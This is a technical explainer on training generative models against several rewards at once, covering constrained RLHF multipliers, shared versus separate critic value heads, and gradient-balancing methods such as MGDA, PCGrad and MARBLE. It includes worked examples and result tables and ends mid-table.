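*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also objects that the theory behind multipliers guarantees only that the models produced during training meet the limit on average. The five image-editing models from earlier show how this can happen. Suppose the developer wants the highest instruction score with a preservation score of at least 0.75. The right choice is model C, but a multiplier method maximises a weighted sum at any given moment, and no weighted sum could select C. Below a multiplier of 1.5 the method selects B, which breaks the limit, and above 1.5 it selects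 D, which preserves more than the limit requires. The multiplier can swing back and forth across 1.5, so that the limit holds on average while the final model is whichever of the two training stopped at. The paper instead proposes a large fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost is over the limit.

Multipliers can also stop training from pushing a reward too far. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) observe that each reward model tracks quality only up to a certain score. They set that score as the target for each reward and use the multipliers as weights that change to keep the model at the target. Safe RLHF's multiplier can't go below zero, but theirs range from −1 to 1. A reward below its target gets a positive weight, and one above it can get a negative weight, so that training pulls the score back down.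 They report that this kept each reward within its useful range and improved performance on their evaluation.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) re-implemented the method with a single reward model. The researchers first trained models on the reward with no KL penalty and plotted the scores against a trusted "gold" model to find the turning point. They then trained a new model to reach that score while staying as close as possible to the original model. The original method keeps its multipliers in range with a smooth function (tanh). This made the multipliers react too slowly and stay high after the model had reached its target, so the researchers cut them off at −1 and 1 instead.

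The hard part is finding the targets, which requires a measure of quality that the developer trusts more than the reward, at least for long enough to see where the two diverge. Moskovitz and colleagues found that correlations between rewards significantly affect where the turning points lie, so finding each target separately isn't enough when there are several rewards. Their adaptive version searches for the targets during a single training run, which avoids the preliminary runs but still depends on the trusted measure.

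## One value head for all rewards, or one for each

When PPO trains on several rewards, its critic can have one shared value head for all of them or a separate head for each. Liang and colleagues got higher scores on all three of their rewards with separate heads. In theory, the choice makes no difference if the critic predicts perfectly, so the benefit must come from how it affects the prediction errors of real critics.

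### A diffusion model as critic

A critic for an image generator has to predict the score of a picture that may still be mostly noise. Earlier critics worked in pixel space. At each step they estimated what the finished picture would look like, decoded it and gave it to a vision model such as CLIP. But early estimates are blurry and unlike the images that vision models learned from. Liang and colleagues start instead from a copy of the diffusion model itself, which already knows how to read noisy latents. Their critic works like this:

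1. The copied network takes in the noisy latent $x_t$, the step number $t$ and the prompt $c$, just as it would when generating a picture.
2. Small added layers collect information from the network's internal features. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a learnable "summary" vector gathers it from the features at the end of the network. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which is a transformer, similar vectors gather it at layers 7, 15 and 23, and the critic joins the results together.
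3. The value head, a small neural network, turns this information into a predicted reward.
4. Once the picture is finished, training moves the prediction towards the reward that the picture received.

The added layers also receive the step number directly, although the copied network already has it. This raised the final score from 0.3496 to 0.3642 in training on HPS. Giving the value head the prompt as well did not raise it further (0.3630).

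The added layers start untrained, so their first predictions are poor and would make the policy's updates noisy. Liang and colleagues therefore begin with *value pretraining*, in which the policy generates pictures but only the critic learns from them. On GenEval with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 15 iterations of pretraining raised the final score from 0.5419 to 0.6392. Longer pretraining helped less, with 0.6138 after 50 iterations and 0.5932 after 100. They don't explain why. The critic may have overfitted to the starting model's pictures, or pretraining may have left fewer of the 300 iterations for the policy to learn.

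*T1* (2026) describes a similar warm-up for language models trained to carry out long tasks in a computer terminal. The developers first train the critic for one pass through the data alongside a policy that they then discard. They start training the real policy only after that.

After pretraining, the policy and the critic train together, and the critic's predictions serve as the baseline for PPO's advantages.

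On Stable Diffusion 1.5, training with this critic reached an HPS of 0.3912. Pixel-space critics built from CLIP, BLIP (another vision-language model) and the HPS model reached 0.3323, 0.3612 and 0.3495. They also took 28 to 35 seconds to compute their predictions, compared with 10 for this critic. GRPO, which uses no critic, reached 0.3779, higher than all three pixel-space critics. *Le Critique* (2026), a paper on critics for language models, likewise notes that critic-free methods often do better when the critic is poorly fitted.

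### One network with several heads

For several rewards, Liang and colleagues keep one copied network and give it a small value head for each reward. Each head learns its own scale and offset, and the expensive part of the computation happens only once. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) uses the same arrangement for robots and trains all the heads on a single loss:

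$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(G^{(k)} - V^{(k)}(s)\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $V^{(k)}(s)$ is the prediction of head $k$ in state $s$, and $G^{(k)}$ is the total reward of type $k$ from $s$ onward (the robot paper estimates it partly from the critic's own later predictions). For a picture, $G^{(k)}$ is its final score on reward $k$. If each picture receives only the reward that matches its prompt, as the appendix by Liang and colleagues suggests, only one head has a target for that picture.

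A critic with a shared head has one output. If every picture receives all the rewards, that output predicts their weighted sum. If each picture receives only one reward, it has to predict CLIPScore for some pictures and GenEval for others.

Separate heads could also be useful after training, because users could set the weight of each reward while generating a picture. Liang and colleagues steer denoising by adding a small step along the critic's gradient with respect to the noisy latent, in the direction that raises the predicted reward. On HPS with Stable Diffusion 1.5, one steered picture scored higher than the best of several unsteered ones. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a steered picture scored lower than the best of several but higher than a single unsteered picture. They report steering results only for individual rewards.

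### Perfect critics would agree

A critic trained on squared error learns to predict an average. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, give the short proof. For a state $s$, the derivative of the expected squared error is $2\,(V(s) - \mathbb{E}[G \mid s])$, which is zero when the prediction equals the average reward that follows from that state. The ideal head for reward $m$ therefore predicts

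$$V^{(m)}(x_t,t,c) = \mathbb{E}[\,r_m \mid x_t, c\,].$$

An ideal shared head predicts the average of the weighted sum, which is

$$V(x_t,t,c) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_m w_m r_m \,\Big|\, x_t, c\Big] = \sum_m w_m V^{(m)}(x_t,t,c).$$

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, however strongly the rewards conflict or agree. The advantages are therefore the same too:

$$R - V = \sum_m w_m\,\big(r_m - V^{(m)}\big).$$

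Suppose GenEval and HPS each have a weight of 0.5. Halfway through a picture, ideal separate heads predict final scores of 0.60 and 0.30, and the finished picture scores 1 and 0.27. The separate advantages are +0.40 and −0.03, so the weighted total is +0.185. An ideal shared head predicts a weighted sum of 0.45. The actual weighted sum is 0.635, so the advantage is again +0.185.

Errors in the critic's predictions do not bias the policy's updates on average, at least with the settings that Liang and colleagues use. If the prediction for a noisy latent is 0.1 too high, the advantage of every next step from that latent is 0.1 too low. This error is the same whichever step the policy takes, so it cancels out of the expected gradient, as any baseline does. Apart from side effects through clipping and normalisation, it only adds noise. Separate heads can therefore help only by making the predictions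 more accurate, which reduces the noise.

That may still be a large benefit. Wang and colleagues changed how a language model's critic represents and learns its predictions, and a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on mathematics tests rose from 34.6% to 41.6%. *Start Classifying* (2026) made the critic predict a probability for each of many possible reward values instead of a single number, which raised average accuracy on a different set of tests from 15.9% to 18.7%. Neither paper changed the rewards or the rule for updating the policy.

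### Why scale matters to a shared head

Suppose half the pictures pass the GenEval check, and a preference score has a standard deviation of 0.03. The GenEval reward then has a variance of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, and the preference score has a variance of $0.03^2 = 0.0009$, which is about 278 times smaller. These variances are the mean squared errors of a critic that has learned only the average of each reward.

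Nearly all the critic's training signal comes from GenEval. Learning to predict the preference score perfectly would lower the critic's squared error by 0.0009, while learning to predict just 1% of the variance in GenEval would lower it by 0.0025.

GenEval is also a noisy target. A picture with an even chance of passing gets a reward of 0 or 1, which is about 0.5 away from the correct prediction. In a shared head, the same weights predict every reward, so this noise also disturbs the preference predictions. Suppose it typically leaves an error of 0.05 in each prediction, or a squared error of 0.0025. That adds only 1% to the variance of the GenEval advantage, but it raises the variance of the preference advantage from 0.0009 to 0.0034, so training needs almost four times as many pictures to estimate the preference gradient equally well.

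Developers could miss this if they look only at the critic's overall accuracy. *T1* tracks *explained variance*, the share of the variation in rewards that the critic accounts for:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G - V)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)}.$$

Explained variance is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a constant prediction and negative for predictions worse than that. Suppose the critic in the example also learns to explain half the variance of GenEval. Its explained variance is then 0.49 for the two rewards together (ignoring any difference between their averages) but −2.8 for the preference score alone. Computing explained variance separately for each reward would reveal the problem.

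Separate value heads partly solve the problem of rewards whose errors differ greatly in size. Only the preference score changes the weights of the preference head. AdamW divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so the preference head can learn about as fast as the GenEval head even though its errors are far smaller. In a shared head, the large GenEval gradients set that divisor for every reward, so the preference score contributes little to each update.

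Putting the rewards on a common scale before training would also solve this part of the problem, even with a shared head. Liang and colleagues normalise neither the rewards nor the critic's targets.

### Guessing which reward applies

When each picture receives only one reward, a shared head must also infer from the prompt which reward that will be. A prompt such as "a red bicycle" could come from any of the three datasets. If it is equally likely to be scored by GenEval, with an average of 0.90, or by HPS, with an average of 0.30, the best single prediction is 0.60. Every picture scored by HPS then gets an advantage of about −0.30, whether good or bad, while the difference between a good picture and an ordinary one is only about 0.03. These offsets cancel out over enough pictures, but in any one batch they can outweigh the preference signal.

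Separate heads avoid the problem because the training program selects the head that matches the reward in use. Some of their benefit may therefore come from this information about which reward applies. A shared head could have the same information if the critic received the reward's name as an input, but Liang and colleagues did not test that. Their finding that the value head doesn't need the prompt comes from training on HPS alone, where the head doesn't have to identify the reward.

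Their published scores give a rough limit on how much this could matter. Suppose the training pictures score about as well as the test pictures, and a shared head always predicts the average of the three rewards. The typical gap between that prediction and the average of the reward that applies would be:

| Model | Before training | After joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
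| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.02 | 0.30 |

The gap grows because GenEval rises much more than the other two rewards, especially on the newer model. A real shared head would do better than this, since a prompt for four giraffes, for example, strongly suggests that GenEval will score the picture.

### The test on Stable Diffusion 1.5

Liang and colleagues compared the two designs on CLIPScore, HPS and GenEval with equal weights. The scores for the untrained model and GRPO come from their main comparison.

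| Training | CLIPScore | HPSv2.1 | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2250 | 0.1727 | 0.1558 |
| PPO, shared head | 0.2804 | 0.3138 | 0.4238 |
| PPO, separate heads | 0.2896 | 0.3441 | 0.4986 |
| GRPO, no critic | 0.2811 | 0.3474 | 0.4688 |

PPO scores higher on every reward with separate value heads than with a shared one. GRPO, which has no critic, also beats PPO with a shared head on every reward, though by only 0.0007 on CLIPScore. PPO with separate heads beats GRPO on CLIPScore and GenEval but is slightly behind on HPS. These results support using a critic for joint training on this model only if it has separate heads.

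The shared head lost 14% of the gain achieved with separate heads on CLIPScore, 18% on HPS and 22% on GenEval. Differences in reward scale don't explain this pattern, because CLIPScore and HPS vary over narrow ranges, so a shared head should hurt them most and barely affect GenEval. Confusion about which reward applies doesn't explain the GenEval loss either. Even a head that always predicted the average of the three rewards would be only about 0.12 too low for GenEval at the end of training, which adds just 6% to the variance of a check that half the pictures pass.

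A more likely cause is that the shared head predicted GenEval itself poorly, perhaps because it did not learn which prompts are hard. Liang and colleagues could check this by measuring the critics' accuracy for each reward, but they report only the policy's final scores.

The experiment also covers only one model and again gives only one number per setting. Chance could plausibly account for the 0.009 difference on CLIPScore, but is less likely to account for the 0.075 difference on GenEval. More importantly, the experiment did not test a shared head on normalised rewards, a simpler fix that might have closed much of the gap. The result therefore supports separate heads only over a shared head on raw rewards.

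### What separate heads leave unsolved

All the heads read the same network, so their errors still meet there. If a head is a single linear layer with weights $\mathbf{w}$, *Start Classifying* gives the gradient that reaches the network's final features $\mathbf{h}$ as $2\,(V - r)\,\mathbf{w}$. With a shared head, every reward pushes $\mathbf{h}$ along the same line. With separate heads, the total push on a picture that receives several rewards is

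$$\sum_m 2\,\big(V^{(m)} - r_m\big)\,\mathbf{w}_m,$$

so each reward can change the features in its own direction. (The heads that Liang and colleagues use are small nonlinear networks, so their directions also vary from one picture to the next.)

Giving a critic more outputs does not always make it better. In one experiment in *Start Classifying*, a critic that assigned each reward to exactly one of many possible values led to an average accuracy of 14.9%, compared with 15.9% for an ordinary critic with one output. Accuracy improved over the ordinary critic only when each target was spread over neighbouring values.

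The rewards also still push the shared network unequally. The factor $V^{(m)} - r_m$ is typically about 0.5 for the GenEval reward in the earlier example and 0.03 for the preference score, so GenEval pushes about 17 times as hard. Dividing each reward by its own spread before training the critic would help here too.

With separate heads, the developer still has to combine several advantages into one policy update. Adding them with fixed weights gives the same total as an ideal shared head, and any conflicts between the rewards remain. But separate heads also let the developer normalise each advantage by its own spread before adding them, which a shared head's single prediction does not allow. Liu and colleagues normalise each advantage separately in GDPO, using group averages instead of a critic. With this normalisation, the choice of head matters even if the critic is perfect. The robot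 paper instead computes a policy gradient for each reward and adjusts the gradients that conflict.

Liang and colleagues normalise all the advantages together, which can let GenEval dominate. This may also explain why, on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, their method did much better than GRPO on GenEval in joint training but worse on HPS:

| Reward | PPO alone | GRPO alone | PPO jointly | GRPO jointly |
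|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.3029 | 0.3006 | 0.2772 | 0.2803 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.3642 | 0.3604 | 0.3130 | 0.3392 |
| GenEval | 0.9758 | 0.9620 | 0.9241 | 0.7705 |

Suppose each reward applies to a third of the pictures in a batch, and the advantages have standard deviations of 0.5 for GenEval, 0.03 for HPS and 0.02 for CLIPScore. The standard deviation of the whole batch is about 0.29. After PPO divides by this figure, a typical GenEval advantage is 1.7 and a typical HPS advantage is 0.1. GRPO in its usual form divides by the spread within each prompt's group, so a typical advantage is about 1 for every reward. This difference in scaling would favour GenEval under PPO and the other two rewards under GRPO.

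The single-reward results support this explanation. Scale makes no difference when there is only one reward, and in those runs PPO was slightly ahead of GRPO on all three rewards. It fell behind on HPS and CLIPScore only in joint training. However, the same imbalance should have appeared on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where PPO was ahead of GRPO on CLIPScore and almost level on HPS. The two models also had different critic learning rates and clipping ranges. Scale is therefore a plausible but not established cause. Repeating the joint run with each reward's advantages normalised separately would test whether scale is responsible.

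### The same design in language models

*Reward-Wise Value Estimation for Multi-Reward Optimization in Large Language Models* also gives a single critic one head for each reward. In experiments on mathematical reasoning and multi-turn search tasks, this consistently improved the critic's learning, where any benefit has to begin, and the policy PPO produced.

The paper also proves that the loss with several heads has a lower *irreducible error* than the loss with one. This is the error that remains even with the best possible predictions. If one head has to predict whichever reward comes up, it is easy to see why. For any given state,

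$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \mathbb{E}_m\big[\mathrm{Var}(r \mid m)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_m\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid m]\big),$$

where $m$ is the reward that applies. Separate heads remove the second term, which comes from the different averages of the rewards.

If the single head predicts the sum of the rewards, the comparison depends on how the rewards vary together. Take two pass/fail rewards that each have an even chance of success. The lowest mean squared errors of two separate heads add up to 0.5, however the rewards are related. If the rewards always agree, their sum is 0 or 2, and the lowest error a single head can reach is 1. If they always disagree, the sum is always 1 and a single head can predict it perfectly. In both cases, ideal separate heads and an ideal single head give the policy identical total advantages. A lower irreducible error therefore does not show by itself that the policy will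 learn better, and the experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem.

### Fully separate critics

Safe RLHF uses one critic model for helpfulness and another for harm. The critics share no weights, so errors in predicting harm cannot affect predictions of helpfulness.

The main drawback of separate critics is the memory they need. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that the critic is typically a full-sized language model and doubles the memory needed for training. By the same reckoning, two critics would triple it, and five rewards would need six large models in total. Separate critics also can't share what they learn. A single network that has learned to recognise four giraffes in a noisy latent could use that ability to predict both GenEval and CLIPScore, but two separate networks would each have to learn it.

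Smaller critics would need less compute and memory. *VETTA* (2026) builds its critic from only some of the layers of the policy's pretrained model. It has two value heads, but both predict the outcome of the same task, one before each turn of a conversation with tools and the other before each token.

### Older versions in games and robots

The idea of learning a separate value for each reward predates its use in image generators. *Reward-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) traces its version to the Hybrid Reward Architecture, a method for agents that choose among a fixed set of actions. The paper describes the method as splitting the reward into parts and learning a separate value for each. But each head's value is calculated as if the agent will go on to choose whatever action is best for that head's own reward.

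Separate value heads can give a different total from a single head if each one predicts the result of the best action for its own reward. Suppose an agent can go left and earn 1 point of reward A, or go right and earn 1 point of reward B. Each head predicts 1, so together they predict 2, although no action earns more than 1. Huang and colleagues avoid this by making every head predict the result of the action that the current policy chooses. The critic of Liang and colleagues also predicts the results of the current policy, so its values add up correctly.

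Huang and colleagues trained a two-legged robot on six rewards, including ones for moving forward, staying upright and using little motor power. A low total reward doesn't show whether the robot had bad posture or used too much motor force. Their critic shares its lower layers across the rewards but has a separate last layer for each, and it outperformed a critic with a single value for the summed reward. But their policy learns by following the critic's gradient, so the critic's errors can directly affect the policy. PPO, as Liang and colleagues use it, compares the critic's predictions with actual rewards, so separate heads may help less there than they did with the robot.

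### A case where separate heads were less stable

Wang and colleagues found that separate heads made training less stable in TPPO, but their heads did not predict different rewards. TPPO estimates the chance that a language model's answer will be correct. It starts with an initial estimate and adds a small correction after each token, working in log-odds so that the probability stays between 0 and 1. The usual version uses one head for both the initial estimate and the corrections, while the less stable version used a separate head for each.

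Only the sum of the starting estimate and the corrections has a target, and many combinations give nearly the same sum. Different runs of the two-head version settled on different combinations. Its starting estimates were also much more spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.30 in log-odds instead of 0.005. This ambiguity doesn't arise when each reward has its own head, because each head then has its own target. So the result is a reason to avoid splitting one value into parts, but it is little evidence about whether to give each reward its own head.

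### When separate heads should help most

Separate heads should help most when the rewards have very different scales or averages and the developer has not normalised them. The benefit should be larger if each output receives only one reward and the prompt gives few clues about which one. If the rewards already share a common scale and every output receives all of them, the values are much easier for a shared head to predict.

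Separate heads are also useful when the reward weights change during training. Suppose a critic predicts 0.5 for accuracy and 0.9 for conciseness, and the weights change from 0.5 each to 0.75 for accuracy and 0.25 for conciseness. The correct prediction for the weighted sum falls from 0.70 to 0.60. Separate heads give the new value at once, because only the weights in the sum have changed. A shared head keeps predicting 0.70 until further training corrects it, and if the weights keep changing, as they do in COVER and Safe RLHF, its predictions are always somewhat out of date.

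The choice also matters more when training relies more on the critic. Liang and colleagues compare each prediction with the final reward. PPO can instead use the change between one prediction and the next, or a mixture of the two methods, which reduces noise when the reward comes many steps later. But errors in the later predictions no longer cancel out on average, so an inaccurate head can push the policy in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary PPO critics for language models were right about whether the chance of success had risen or fallen only about half the time, no better than guessing. Those critics had only one reward to predict, so separate heads would not fix this problem.

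## Combining the gradients instead of the scores

A training run that keeps a separate advantage for each reward can also compute a separate gradient for each. An algorithm can then search for an update that raises every reward, instead of using the update that comes from adding up the scores. Researchers have tried this on image generators and language models. It often works better than summing the raw rewards, but much of the improvement seems to come from normalising the rewards separately, which doesn't require separate gradients.

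### Measuring a conflict

Let $g_k$ be the gradient for reward $k$, the direction in which small changes to the weights raise that reward fastest. If training moves the weights by a small step $\eta d$, reward $k$ changes by about $\eta\, g_k \cdot d$. The cosine test for conflict between two gradients also works for one gradient and the shared update:

$$\cos(d, g_k) = \frac{g_k \cdot d}{\|g_k\|\,\|d\|}.$$

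A cosine of 1 means that the update points in the same direction as the gradient of reward $k$, and a negative cosine means that the update lowers reward $k$.

In a model with only two parameters, the gradient might be $(3, 0)$ for GenEval and $(-1, 1)$ for HPS. Their average is $(1, 0.5)$, which has a cosine of 0.89 with the GenEval gradient and −0.32 with the HPS gradient. A step along the average therefore raises GenEval and lowers HPS, even though the two rewards are weighted equally.

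The cosine between the two gradients themselves is −0.71, but that alone doesn't make their average harmful. If the GenEval gradient were $(1, 0)$, the cosine would be the same, but the average would be $(0, 0.5)$, which raises HPS and leaves GenEval unchanged. The average of two equally long gradients never points against either of them. HPS falls in the example because the GenEval gradient is about twice as long as the HPS gradient.

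With more rewards, the average can still follow the majority even when the gradients have equal lengths. *MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) illustrates this with four similar gradients and a fifth that opposes them. Counting conflicting pairs of rewards, as *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* does, therefore measures something different from comparing the shared update with each reward's gradient.

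### Two ways to find a shared direction

**MGDA**, the multiple gradient descent algorithm, takes the shortest vector that a weighted average of the gradients can produce:

$$\min_{\alpha}\ \Big\|\sum_k \alpha_k g_k\Big\|^2 \quad\text{with } \alpha_k \ge 0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k = 1.$$

For two conflicting gradients, the weight on the first is

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{\|g_2\|^2 - g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_1-g_2\|^2} = \frac{2+3}{17} = 0.29.$$

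The update is $0.29\,(3,0) + 0.71\,(-1,1) = (0.18, 0.71)$. Its dot product with each gradient is 0.53, so both rewards rise by the same amount. For a step of a given length, this direction maximises the smaller of the two gains. If the shortest vector is zero, no small step can raise all the rewards, and MGDA stops. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025), which adapts MGDA to language models, argues that MGDA cannot account for a user's preferences among the possible trade-offs.

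MGDA also gives more weight to shorter gradients. If two gradients are at right angles and have lengths of 3 and 0.1, the shorter one gets 99.9% of the weight and the update has a length of only 0.1. A reward that the model already satisfies has a tiny gradient, so it can nearly halt training on the others. Vári-Kakas and colleagues built a two-parameter problem in which both objectives have the same best point. Plain MGDA stalled before reaching it. With the gradients first scaled to unit length, MGDA reached it in 319 steps, compared with 1,201 for equal weights.

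**PCGrad**, short for projected conflicting gradients, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. If $g_1 \cdot g_2$ is negative, it replaces $g_1$ with

$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\,g_2 = (3,0) + 1.5\,(-1,1) = (1.5, 1.5).$$

In the same way, $g_2$ becomes $(0, 1)$. The average of the two is $(0.75, 1.25)$, which raises both rewards. With more than two rewards, PCGrad makes these corrections one after another, usually in random order. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) applies them to each module of the network separately, because the gradients conflict far more in some modules than in others. *MCPDisCo* (2026), which uses PCGrad on two rewards for a language-model agent, warns that the correction doesn't guarantee steady improvement, since real steps have a finite size and the gradients are noisy estimates.

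| Method | Update | GenEval's share of the weight | Cosine with GenEval | Cosine with HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (1.00, 0.50) | 50% | 0.89 | −0.32 |
| MGDA | (0.18, 0.71) | 29% | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| MGDA on unit-length gradients, rescaled | (0.32, 0.78) | 32% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| PCGrad | (0.75, 1.25) | 35% | 0.51 | 0.24 |

Every update in the table is a weighted sum of the two original gradients. PCGrad's is $0.67\,g_1 + 1.25\,g_2$. In this example, any weighting that gives GenEval between 25% and 40% of the total raises both rewards, so a developer who happened to choose 33% would need no special method. The gradient methods find such weights without trial and error and can adjust them as the gradients change.

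### MARBLE step by step

Zhao and colleagues apply MGDA to image generation. Their method, MARBLE, builds on DiffusionNFT, which turns each picture's advantage into a push towards or away from that picture. A full update works as follows:

1. The model generates a batch of pictures and every reward scores each one.
2. Training normalises each reward separately within each prompt, much as GDPO does, so each picture has five advantages.
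3. Each set of advantages gives its own loss, and a backward pass through that loss gives a gradient $g_k$. All five gradients come from the same pictures.
4. Dividing each gradient by its length gives $\hat g_k$.
5. A small quadratic programme finds the coefficients $\alpha_k$ that minimise $\|\sum_k \alpha_k \hat g_k\|^2$. This is MGDA on unit-length gradients.
6. Training multiplies the resulting direction by the average length of the original gradients, which restores a normal step size. It then adds the gradient of the KL penalty, which takes no part in the balancing.

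With five rewards, this takes six backward passes per step. To save time, MARBLE does it only every tenth step. It also smooths the coefficients by adding 70% of the old value to 30% of the new one. Suppose GenEval has a coefficient of 0.2 and no picture in the next batch gets the objects right. The solver may then give GenEval a new value near zero, but smoothing lowers the coefficient only to about 0.14, so GenEval still counts during the next nine steps.

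In those nine steps, training combines the five advantages into one, $\bar A = \sum_k \alpha_k A_k$, and makes a single backward pass for the rewards.

### Why the cheap version is a weighted sum

The single pass works because of the form of the DiffusionNFT loss. For one picture, the loss is

$$\ell = r\,L^+ + (1-r)\,L^-, \qquad r = \frac12 + \frac{A}{2A_{\max}}.$$

Minimising $L^+$ moves the model towards the picture, and minimising $L^-$ moves it away. Neither depends on the advantage $A$, which affects only the mixing number $r$. The constant $A_{\max}$ is set to 5.

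Now combine the gradients for several rewards, using coefficients that add up to 1:

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \nabla \ell_k = \Big(\sum_k \alpha_k r_k\Big)\nabla L^+ + \Big(1-\sum_k \alpha_k r_k\Big)\nabla L^-.$$

Since $r_k$ is a straight-line function of $A_k$, the weighted average of the $r_k$ equals the $r$ computed from the weighted average advantage $\bar A$. The combined gradient is therefore exactly the gradient of one loss that uses $\bar A$. For example, if a picture has an advantage of +2 on OCR and −1 on HPS, with coefficients of 0.6 and 0.4, the two values of $r$ are 0.7 and 0.4, and their weighted average is 0.58. The average advantage is $\bar A = 1.2 - 0.4 = 0.8$, which also gives $r = 0.58$.

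The result holds as long as no advantage exceeds 5 in absolute value, and Zhao and colleagues never saw one that did. It also nearly holds for GRPO and PPO, because their gradients are proportional to the advantage until clipping begins.

In nine steps out of ten, MARBLE uses a weighted sum of separately normalised advantages, with weights that change slowly. It differs from GDPO mainly in how it chooses the weights.

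The quadratic programme finds coefficients for gradients scaled to unit length, but the low-compute steps apply them to the unscaled gradients. With two rewards, these coefficients are always one half each, so in the GenEval and HPS example the low-compute steps would follow the plain average of the gradients, which lowers HPS.

With five rewards, the coefficients can differ because MGDA splits weight among similar gradients. If the gradients for PickScore, HPS and CLIPScore were identical, and those for GenEval and OCR were at right angles to them and to each other, the first three would get 0.11 each and the other two 0.33 each. In the run, HPS stayed below 0.2 for most of training and GenEval often rose to about 0.3. Zhao and colleagues suggest that harder rewards get larger coefficients. The overlap between the preference rewards may explain the pattern just as well, since a reward's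 difficulty is not a direct input to the solver.

### Results with five rewards

Zhao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the five rewards in the table. The last column is a held-out metric.

| Training | GenEval | OCR | PickScore | CLIPScore | HPSv2.1 | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, without guidance | 0.24 | 0.12 | 20.51 | 0.237 | 0.204 | 5.13 |
| Weighted sum of raw rewards | 0.92 | 0.91 | 21.53 | 0.267 | 0.300 | 6.15 |
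| Equal coefficients, normalised advantages | 0.86 | 0.89 | 22.64 | 0.272 | 0.346 | 6.55 |
| Coefficients solved at every step | 0.92 | 0.92 | 21.32 | 0.267 | 0.301 | 5.89 |
| MARBLE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 22.83 | 0.286 | 0.355 | 6.59 |

MARBLE beats the weighted sum on every reward. The gain on CLIPScore is less impressive than it looks, because the untrained model already reaches 0.285 with classifier-free guidance. The full method's scores also vary somewhat, with a PickScore of 22.62 and a GenEval score of 0.93 in a second set of results.

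MARBLE adds little overhead. It ran at 0.97 times the speed of weighted-sum training, compared with 0.56 times when it solved for the coefficients at every step. Both versions used 67 GB of memory per GPU, while weighted-sum training used 59 GB.

### What the conflict figures measure

Zhao and colleagues also compared each reward's gradient with two update directions: the plain average of the five gradients and MARBLE's full solution.

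| | Plain average | MARBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cosine with any reward | −0.13 | +0.37 |
| Average cosine | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Batches with a negative cosine | 80% | 0% |

These figures come from only five mini-batches, so 80% means four batches, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%.

MARBLE's 0% is mathematically guaranteed, because the solution to the quadratic programme can't point against any of the gradients used to compute it. Computing the direction on one batch and measuring the cosines on another would be more informative, because it would show how much of the agreement remains despite the noise.

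The 80% figure applies to the plain average of gradients from separately normalised advantages, which Zhao and colleagues call the "weighted-sum direction". They prove that this average is the update with equal coefficients. It differs from the update of the weighted-sum baseline, which adds the raw rewards before normalising. Training with equal coefficients raised all five rewards far above what the untrained model scored without guidance, so frequent conflict within single batches didn't prevent large gains over a whole run.

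The conflict may also be mild. If the five unit-length gradients were at right angles to one another, MARBLE's direction would have a cosine of 0.45 with each. The measured cosine is 0.37, which would imply a cosine of about −0.08 between any two gradients if every pair had the same cosine.

### Which parts of MARBLE matter

Normalising the advantages separately, with equal coefficients throughout, achieves about 85% of MARBLE's improvement over the weighted sum on both PickScore and HPS. Adaptive coefficients mainly improve the GenEval and OCR scores, which lag under equal coefficients. They also account for most of the gain on CLIPScore.

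Avoiding conflict at every step does not explain the gains from combining gradients. The version that solves for the coefficients at each step never moves against any reward's gradient on the current batch, apart from the effects of the KL penalty and the optimiser's own adjustments, but it scored about the same as the weighted sum of raw rewards and much worse than equal coefficients on PickScore and HPS. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to noise in coefficients computed from a single batch.

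Their tests of the smoothing support this. When each update kept only 10% of the old coefficients, OCR fell to 0.80 and HPS to 0.292, and none of the five rewards scored higher than with equal coefficients. Keeping 90% also gave lower scores than the default of 70%. Refreshing the coefficients every 20 steps instead of every 10 lowered HPS to 0.332. Of the seven reported combinations of smoothing and refresh interval, only the default beat equal coefficients on all five rewards. They chose the default by comparing final scores, whereas equal coefficients need no tuning.

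Training failed altogether when the gradients were not scaled to unit length. The coefficients then depended mostly on each gradient's length, the weakness of plain MGDA described earlier.

Zhao and colleagues did not test fixed but unequal coefficients on normalised advantages, such as 0.3 for GenEval and less for HPS. These might do as well as adaptive ones. They tried unequal fixed weights only in the sum of raw rewards. Their best results came from switching to equal coefficients for a short final stage, so even the adaptive method gained from a schedule chosen by hand.

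### APEX: the opposite response to conflict

*APEX* (2026) appeared four months before MARBLE and also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on several rewards. It normalises the rewards much as GDPO does but adds them with changing weights, and it measures each reward's gradient only to set those weights. Each reward gets a priority,

$$\Psi_k = \text{gradient share} \times \text{conflict factor} \times \text{headroom factor},$$

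and a softmax turns the priorities into weights. The gradient share is the length of that reward's gradient divided by the total length of all the gradients. The conflict factor is 1 when the reward conflicts with no other and falls towards 0 as its cosines with the others become more negative. The headroom factor rises from 1 to 2 the further the reward is from an estimate of its maximum.

| Training | OCR | PickScore | DeQA (absence of visual flaws) | Aesthetics |
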